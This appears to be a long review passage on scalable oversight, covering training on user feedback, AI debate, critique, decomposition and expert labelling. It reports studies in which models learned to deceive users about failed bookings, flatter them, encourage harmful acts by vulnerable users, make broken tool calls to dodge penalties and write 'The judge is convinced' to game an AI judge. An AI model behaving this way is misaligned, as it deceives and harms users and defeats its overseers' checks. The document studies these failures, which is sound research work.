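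Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give a thumbs up or down. The chatbot trained on this feedback over several rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds:

- **Therapy:** it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
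- **Travel bookings:** the booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users could not see the error.
- **Advice:** it left out the risks of a harmful choice, such as starting to smoke, that users were likely to enjoy in the short term.
- **Politics:** it agreed strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users easy to exploit. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to give sensible advice to the majority and harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2%. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

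A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing harmful behavior that occurs in 2% of all conversations, just as random check items can miss a rare misconception. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users was also indistinguishable from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behavior.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples during training, up to three quarters of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. In the booking setting, though, this led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and start talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they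 really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was much worse at detecting this behavior.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can lead a model to single out a small group of users, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them. The researchers also assumed that the users' vulnerability was visible in the conversation, since the model could not single them out otherwise.

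### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta has since tried something similar with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's AI assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were based on trained annotators' judgments.

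They compared three versions with live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight that training gave to hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model used the word "bye" more because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to receive one. It learned to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the most heavily trained version kept wishing them a good day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

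This happened even though the reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the comparison could not show what would happen when one was. The reward model was also poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, so training on it alone would have done little to reward accuracy.

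The fall in helpfulness is only a reward model's estimate. The team knew the weights involved a trade-off when it chose them, and judged that the lower one struck a healthy balance. Even with the higher weight, more than 99.8% of messages received no heart, so reactions to a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of messages shaped the tone of the rest.

This problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It has not published an experiment that separates the causes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

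OpenAI's account helps explain why nobody stopped the release. The company's automated tests looked good, but none that could block a launch measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

The trial could not have provided an independent check, because it measured success partly by thumbs up and down, the same signal OpenAI had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. OpenAI saw that the behavior was wrong only after two days of public use. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added tests for flattery and said it would block future releases over problems with behavior, even when user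 trials look good.

A model can also exploit loopholes without flattering or deceiving anyone. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a programming assistant that is trained on its users' reactions. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the assistant called a tool incorrectly, such as by sending a garbled request to open a file. The assistant learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor solved the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. This was easy because a program can detect a broken call, but spotting a convincing false explanation requires knowledge of the subject.

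### Can a mistaken judge still teach the right goal?

A different approach is to leave the judge's feedback unchanged and interpret it better. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that this approval contains correct information about what people want, because they wanted the robot to grasp the ball and believed that it had. A developer who knew what they believed could reward grasping instead of hovering.

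Lang and Forré describe a judge who values certain features of the AI's work and adds them up:

judge's score = sum of (value of each feature × how strongly the judge believes it is present)

deserved score = sum of (value of each feature × how strongly it is actually present)

The developer wants to find the values, which are the same in both lines. Suppose a judge of computer programs cares about whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. She gives a score of 5 to a program that works but has a hole she hasn't noticed. If the developer knows what she believes, he can infer from the score that a working program is worth 5 to her, but not how she values security holes, which might be worth −10 or +10. A model trained on such scores could add holes to its programs without contradicting any of her feedback.

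Now suppose she sees a second working program, notices its security hole and gives it −5. A hole must therefore be worth −10, since 5 − 10 = −5. The developer can work out from this one score that the first program also deserved −5, not the 5 she gave it when she missed its hole.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The developer can recover every deserved score if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge has at some point believed she was seeing. This holds even if she is wrong about many individual cases. But if she never notices a flaw that matters to her, the developer cannot learn from her feedback how much she dislikes it, and more feedback of the same kind will not help.

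Outside knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child named Alice rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Working out how much she likes or dislikes each of these four features normally takes at least four ratings, but three are enough if the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

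Under this theory, a misconception shared by a whole class of novices may be the easiest kind of error to allow for, because a single description of what the students believe fits all of them, although it is the hardest kind to remove by voting. If the people training a model know that physics beginners expect a thrown ball to carry an upward force, they can treat the beginners' approval of that explanation as a vote for true explanations. Random misunderstandings would require a separate description of each student. In either case, someone has to know both what the students believe and what is true.

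Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable AI model for both purposes. Its internal representation of an answer would stand in for the features that are really present. For the judge's beliefs, they propose telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested either idea. The gaps in an earlier version's knowledge may be quite different from a person's, and a model that can describe how people think may not represent the world internally as they do.

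Lang and Forré's guarantee also assumes that people's values add up in this simple way and that the judge can give an exact score. It does not hold in general when the judge gives preference comparisons instead.

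## Can help from AI let novices judge work beyond their own knowledge?

Lang and Forré leave the novice's judgment unchanged and correct for its errors afterwards. Another option is to improve the judgment by giving the novice help from an AI model. That help has to make up for a large gap in knowledge between novices and experts. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, with free use of the web and after spending more than 30 minutes on average. Experts got 65% right.

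Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. A majority vote among the non-experts would not have helped much on the hardest 198 questions. This set includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not, so the right answer never had a majority.

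GPT-4 scored 39% on those 198 questions when the test came out, and later models have done much better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in September 2026. A novice could not judge such a proof without help.

### A novice, a model and an expert

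Researchers use a design called sandwiching to test ways of helping novices. They choose a task that a model can do better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts join only at the end to measure the result. For example, people without medical training might try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice. Experts then identify the wrong answers that the non-experts couldn't, which shows the researchers which methods of supervision work.

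Cotra proposed the design in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment, which simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts and letting people chat with the model instead of training it. Two groups of five people answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it. One group had four-option exam questions, many of them specialized. The other had questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

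| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures exclude one person in each group who did better alone than the model did. The others saw the right answer after every question, which would be impossible in real supervision.

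People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but they may not have had to judge its answers at all. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get an exam question right. They suspect that people often gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

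A rough calculation shows that the improvement from 57.2% to 75.4% could have come from pooling what the people and the model knew, without anyone detecting a false claim. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. If they had accepted the model's direct answers to the other questions, and the model had been right on 57.2% of those too, they would have scored 75.6%. The close match with their actual score may be a coincidence.

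Pooling helps less as models improve. Someone who knows only 12% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 91%, hardly better than the model.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people were unlikely to know anything about. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers.

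### Two debaters and a judge who has not read the story

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. A novice who would not find a flaw alone may recognize it when the opposing model points it out. If this happens often enough, training a model to win debates rewards it for telling the truth. The proposal therefore assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

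*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for capable future models. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could reveal short quotations, which the website marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could make a final decision or take a small points penalty to ask for another round.

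Other judges talked to a single adviser, who had to defend one of the two answers, which was correct half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with an adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AI models did help people. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated similar questions for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A preference model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to one adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the stories to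 score at least 89%.

The judges in both experiments lacked information, not expertise. Anyone who can read a story can understand a sentence from it, so a genuine quotation could settle the question. But on questions like those in GPQA, a novice may read a correct passage from a physics textbook and still not see what follows from it.

### Debates on subjects the judge does not know

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a case in between. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were skeptical of it. The researchers gave the debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, reference sources to cite, so they again had material the judges lacked.

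Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, who was right half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference between the methods came from judges who accepted the consensus. Skeptics improved with both methods, and their extra gain from debate was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment without any hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, and members of the public judged the debates. In one debate, the models disagreed over whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had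 never existed would favor the second answer, which was false. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief of this kind.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, an improvement that is probably not due to chance. A single adviser did not help. The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | What only the AI or human experts had | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
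|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | No extra text | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Some benefit therefore seems to remain when the judge lacks expertise, but the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so their true accuracy after the debates could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below chance, at 41.3%, so even a debate that only confused them would have moved them toward 50%. The group with one adviser started near 50%. It had about 80 people, so the 8.9-point gap between the two groups'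 final scores could be due to chance.

Other experiments without a hidden text found less benefit. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other half's, although they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI judges often did as well answering directly as judging a debate.

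Judges who are right 57.6% of the time provide a weak training signal. Under the reward model formula, their judgments give the truthful side a lead of about 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 points when judges are right 88% of the time. A weak signal can still be useful if the judges' errors are random, but training would reward false arguments on any topic where most judges share a misconception.

Combining people's judgments helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had judged the same debate and took a vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up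 only about a quarter of the total. A project could use these confident judgments for training and send the rest to experts.

### When the better arguer is wrong

Asking novices to judge a persuasive model risks rewarding its persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive current models are in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. In the fourth experiment, a model raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

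The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues required a model to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

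These experiments resemble a novice with a single adviser more than a debate, since nobody argued the other side. They also measured opinions on policy, which have no correct answer to check against. Rahman and colleagues' experiment shows the same danger on questions of fact. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. A more persuasive model can make the judge less accurate, as happened with the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

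Supporters of debate reply that persuasive skill helps the honest side more. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament between 20 AI debaters of varying skill, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters won more often when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was greater for the more persuasive debaters. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore made the judge more accurate, whereas making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped false arguments more than true ones.

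Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that truth itself gives an adviser some advantage. An adviser arguing for the right answer persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong, while one arguing for the wrong answer persuaded only 50.7% of those who had started out right. This could be because true claims have better evidence, or because the judges already knew something about COVID-19.

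However, having an opponent in a debate does not cancel out every persuasive trick. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed 369 people debates about detective stories they had not read, in which two models used the same facts to accuse different suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

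The size of this effect may not be typical, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also told the models which tricks to use, so the experiment shows that a debater could gain from learning such tricks, but not whether models would learn them from training. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely than the others to choose that side.

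Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this to speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in every version, so two easy mysteries and two hard ones could have produced the same difference. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, so the truthful side had little advantage, perhaps because the researchers had chosen as the rival suspect the innocent person whom earlier readers most often accused.

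The assumption that truth is easier to defend is therefore best supported where a debater can point to something the judge can check. Short arguments probably help too, because the word limits that Khan's and Carro's teams imposed prevent a model from overwhelming the judge with claims, which was models' main strength in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

### A model that points out flaws

Critique needs only one assistant, which reads an answer and lists its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in answers with and without a model's list. With the list, they found more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. They also rated the answers lower and took only slightly longer. When they used one of the model's criticisms, they edited it only 15.3% of the time.

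People who find more flaws don't necessarily judge more accurately, since a longer list can make a good answer look bad. The model also learned to criticize from the same group of people it later helped, and its criticisms pointed to the kinds of flaws they already knew how to find. This helps against carelessness, but a critic trained by physics beginners would be unlikely to object to the mistaken claim that an upward force keeps acting on a ball after it is thrown.

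A critic with its own knowledge could do more. OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding errors (McAleese et al., 2024). But people who worked with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone (Jain, Bridgers et al., *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Critics also face a trade-off between finding more real flaws and inventing fewer false ones. A novice may have to trust the critic about invented flaws that an expert can dismiss.

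One remedy is to let the model that wrote the answer reply to criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this with AI judges in place of people. A deliberately weakened judge gained more from extra rounds than a stronger one did. The paper reports that the weakened judge, when shown an answer, a criticism and a reply, was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge without the reply. When the judge saw no criticism, the model in training learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers.

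### Breaking a judgment into steps

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several that a novice can answer. A student may not know whether a translation into Lojban is right, but can look up the one verb that differs between two versions.

Suppose that an answer has ten steps and a novice judges each one correctly 95% of the time (invented figures). If the novice accepts only answers in which every step looks right, a sound answer passes 60% of the time and an answer with one false step passes 3% of the time. The method therefore catches most false answers but also rejects many sound ones. If the false step matches a misconception that 70% of novices hold, however, the false answer passes 44% of the time. Dividing the work shows which step needs an expert, but it does not remove the misconception.

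Recchia and colleagues tried a version of this with 106 freelancers, who each researched 48 questions in the same subjects as before. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on the web. Half also received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

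The poor quality of the lists may explain this. Experts thought that only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to help a non-expert, so the experiment fairly tests GPT-4's lists but not decomposition in general. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched, even when those answers were wrong, probably because they found support for part of an answer and took it as support for the whole. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time.

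Breaking up a model's work after the fact has had similar results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the usual long record of steps, people missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

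Some judgments are also hard to break into smaller steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about this, even though it could be just one step in a larger safety assessment. Breaking up a judgment is still worthwhile if every step is easier to judge than the whole.

Where the steps can't be separated, a project can divide the work by field of knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out answers. A heart specialist, for example, might not know what disease a patient has but could say it is not a heart disease. Learners could likewise rule out answers in the part of a subject they have already mastered.

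### Evidence for the judge or a verdict from the AI

An assistant that tells a novice which answer is right can raise accuracy without improving the novice's judgment. If the novice always agrees, the label is just the AI's answer, and adding more novices who consult the same assistant helps little. The label also contains the assistant's mistakes, which the model being trained may well share.

To find out whether AI help lets novices judge work beyond their own knowledge, researchers need to measure how accurate the AI is alone and how people do on the items it gets wrong, as well as people's accuracy with and without help. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured all of these in a task that involved judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained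 its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person working without it.

The fact-checker also estimated its own confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore gave these 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

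They then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Only one kind significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. A display in which the AI argued for both verdicts, like a one-round debate, did not help.

This happened because seeing the AI's verdict made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw only quotations and the verdict was hidden, they were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they scored without help. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on about 85% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly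 worse on the others than people without help.

Majority voting still improved accuracy among people who had seen the quotations. In a larger follow-up, individuals were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences and the majority was right on 84.5%. Five judges with the same individual accuracy and fully independent errors would reach about 90%, so many people shared some mistakes, but the shared quotations had not made everyone err together. Using these votes for the difficult sentences raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

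This is real help, but in a limited role, because people decided about 15% of the labels and the AI decided the rest. The sentences also stated facts that a person could look up, so the result may not carry over to questions that take expertise to understand. As AI improves, the share of items on which people still do better may shrink. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) treats as an open question whether people can still provide meaningful oversight when AI alone outperforms them.

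Developers could instead use another AI model as the judge, but that removes the human check and does not reliably improve debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests without implanted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Stronger debaters may make judging even harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method worked less well as the supervised model became stronger.

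The kind of help that works best for learners may also change with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people for a third round, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help. A project that gives its annotators an assistant would need to have some of them work without it to find out when the assistant stops helping.

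## How much expert checking does novice data need?

Experts can correct the shared mistakes that remain after voting and AI assistance, but their time is expensive. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms recruit specialized professionals for $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. At $100 an hour, a specialist who spends six minutes on an answer costs $10 per label. A project must therefore choose between relying on novices alone, paying experts for some of the labels, and letting a model produce its own labels.

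### Mixing cheap labels with good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured when it is worth mixing cheap and expensive labels. They priced correct labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10. A small model supplied the unreliable labels, and a larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on those first and then on the correct labels. The table gives the best average accuracy for each budget on three yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

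| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is very small, a model learns more about the task from ten rough labels than from one correct label. Once it has learned most of what it can from rough labels, correct labels become the better buy. With a budget of $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 rough labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each.

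The dollar amounts are arbitrary, so the budgets are more useful when read as numbers of expert labels. In this experiment, cheap labels added little once a project could afford about a thousand expert ones. More capable models needed even fewer expert labels. On exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels drew out most of Llama-3 70B's existing ability but were not always enough for the 8B model, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten.

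As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the models already knew a good deal about the tasks, and the cheap labels came from a small model, not people. A task new to the model would probably need more labels of both kinds.

### Repeating the expert check during training

Expert labels collected at the start can lose their value as the model changes. An early check of the student judges in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment would have lost its value in the same way. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether regular expert feedback can prevent this.

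The study used two tasks with no single right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Each model's answers went to a weak grader built from the same model. A stronger Claude model took the place of human experts.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. Training against the weak grader alone recovered only 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans. After a few hundred training steps, the weak grader's scores were still rising while the expert's had begun to fall.

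The more successful method retrained the grader as the model improved:

1. The expert assesses a batch of answers in writing, and the weak grader trains to reproduce those assessments.
2. The model trains against the improved grader for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert assesses a batch of the model's new answers, the grader trains on those too, and the model continues.

This recovered the full gain with a third of the expert grades for stories and a tenth for plans. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the grades. That was still a lot of grading. The lightest version for research plans began with 3,000 expert reports and added 1,500 at each update. At six minutes per report, the first batch alone would take a human expert 300 hours.

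The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. For stories, a grader trained only on scores began to mislead the model within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Projects that pay for experts' time should therefore ask them to explain their scores.

Adding the expert's advice to the grader's instructions, without retraining the grader, took fewer resources but was much less effective. It recovered at most 35% of the gain in any task, and for research plans it did no better than the unaided grader.

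Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert model that gave the feedback also measured the results, so recovering the whole gain means scoring well with that model. Human readers might not have liked the stories as much. The weak grader was also a model, and students might respond differently to an expert's corrections.

### Which items should the experts see?

Evidence is mixed on whether experts should check the items most likely to be wrong instead of a random sample. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the items with the least confident model predictions, accuracy at the $257 budget rose from 77% to 79%, but it did not change at the smaller or larger budgets around it. Ye and Benton tried choosing the answers on which the weak grader was least consistent, or on which its grades differed most from the expert's. Neither method brought its grades closer to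 the expert's than a random sample did, though they tested this only for advice in the grader's instructions, which had room for about ten examples.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human checks to direct a much larger number of AI labels. People carefully checked a small part of several public collections of preference comparisons. Whenever the reward model got a checked comparison wrong, the system found up to eight similar unchecked ones and had AI models relabel them, with related human-checked comparisons as a guide.

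In a test of one round of this process, relabeling by AI models without human guidance raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the starting model. Guiding the AI models with human-checked examples raised it by 1.0 points, and having people do the checking themselves raised it by 2.3 points.

How people checked made a large difference. The same annotators worked under three conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

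- **Only the conversation and the two answers:** the score rose by 0.4 points.
- **Guidelines written for each comparison as well:** it rose by 1.1 points.
- **The full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code that they could run:** it rose by 3.2 points.

Each condition used a different set of comparisons, and the sets could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but the largest is well above that. The annotators were the same people throughout, so the largest gain came from better tools and instructions rather than greater expertise. Projects may do better to spend some of their expert budget on giving existing annotators more time and a way to look things up.

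### Estimating whom to trust

Dawid and Skene's method estimates reliability by comparing people who label the same items, but many preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the need for repeated labels by estimating each annotator's reliability while fitting the reward model. They add a trust value *t* for each annotator to the usual formula:

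P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−t(a − b))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, an annotator with a trust value of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. An annotator with a value of 0 chooses it half the time, so their choices carry no information. An annotator with a value of −1 chooses it 27% of the time, and the method counts their choices as evidence for the other answer. On simulated robot tasks where most annotators were reliable, the method produced good behavior in cases where weighting all annotators equally failed.

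Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one cannot determine from the data alone whether the majority or the minority is right. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore relies on most annotators being reliable. In artificial tests where most were reliable, it chose the right signs about 99% of the time.

A single trust value also ignores that people know some subjects better than others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, instead adjusts the formula that estimates how well an annotator's choice reflects what they really value. A student's judgment could then count fully in a choice between two poems but only a little in a choice between two drug doses. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. Somebody still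 has to estimate what the annotators know, for example by giving them check items on each topic.

### A model that labels its own training data

Another option is to use no human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a large model has already learned what people mean by "correct" or "helpful", and only needs to apply it consistently. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together:

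1. Give eight items random labels.
2. Pick another item, show the model all the items labeled so far, and give the new item the label the model finds most probable.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem that both have the label "true".
4. Score the whole set, and keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
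5. Repeat, sometimes returning to items that already have labels.

The score is

score = weight × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model could guess any label from the rest. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The labels are consistent whether they call honesty and correct code more harmless or lying and cheating more harmless. The first set scores higher because it matches what the model has learned about harmlessness, so each label makes the others easier to predict.

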